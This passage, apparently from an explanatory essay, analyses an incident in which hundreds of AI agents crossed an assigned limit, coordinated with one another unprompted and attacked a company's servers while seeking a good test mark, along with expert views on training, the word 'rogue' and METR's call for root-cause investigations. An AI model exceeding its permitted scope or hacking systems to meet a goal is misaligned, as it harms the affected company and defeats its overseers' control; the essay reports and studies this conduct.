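Better engineering might have contained the agents, and solvable tasks might have removed their reason to leave. Neither possibility explains why hundreds of agents recognised a limit and crossed it. Khlaaf is right about who should answer for the break-in, but investigators still need to find the cause, because a company that only strengthened its barriers would still have agents looking for a way through them.

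The computer scientist Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey, the writer and computer scientist Cal Newport, and the technology site Techdirt all reject the word "rogue". They have the stronger argument if the word suggests a rebellion against humanity, since the agents were trying to get a good mark. But Veiga explained it as meaning only acting beyond an assigned task, and in that sense it is accurate. Some of the agents wrote that they had permission to attack only the test program.

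Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, says that models pursue their goals by any means they have not been trained to avoid. Vishal Misra similarly remarked that the agents did exactly what they were trained to do. Cappos's view also helps explain why an agent in the break-in could help attack a company's servers and then object to sending one of its users an email. Its training may have discouraged manipulating people more effectively than it discouraged hacking. If Cappos is right, developers cannot rely on listing forbidden methods, because a more capable agent will find some that nobody has listed.

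Others told the Associated Press that fears of AI working against people now looked more plausible. Cotra, writing for herself on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" that might be the last. The incident makes the instrumental version of the fear more credible, because the agents found one another and organised the attack without anyone asking them to, but it isn't evidence that they hate anyone.

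The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. METR wants investigators to establish the "motives" behind the worst ones and how training and use produced those motives. Khlaaf might object to the word "motives", but such investigations would also examine the company's decisions, because any motive produced by training would result from something the company did.
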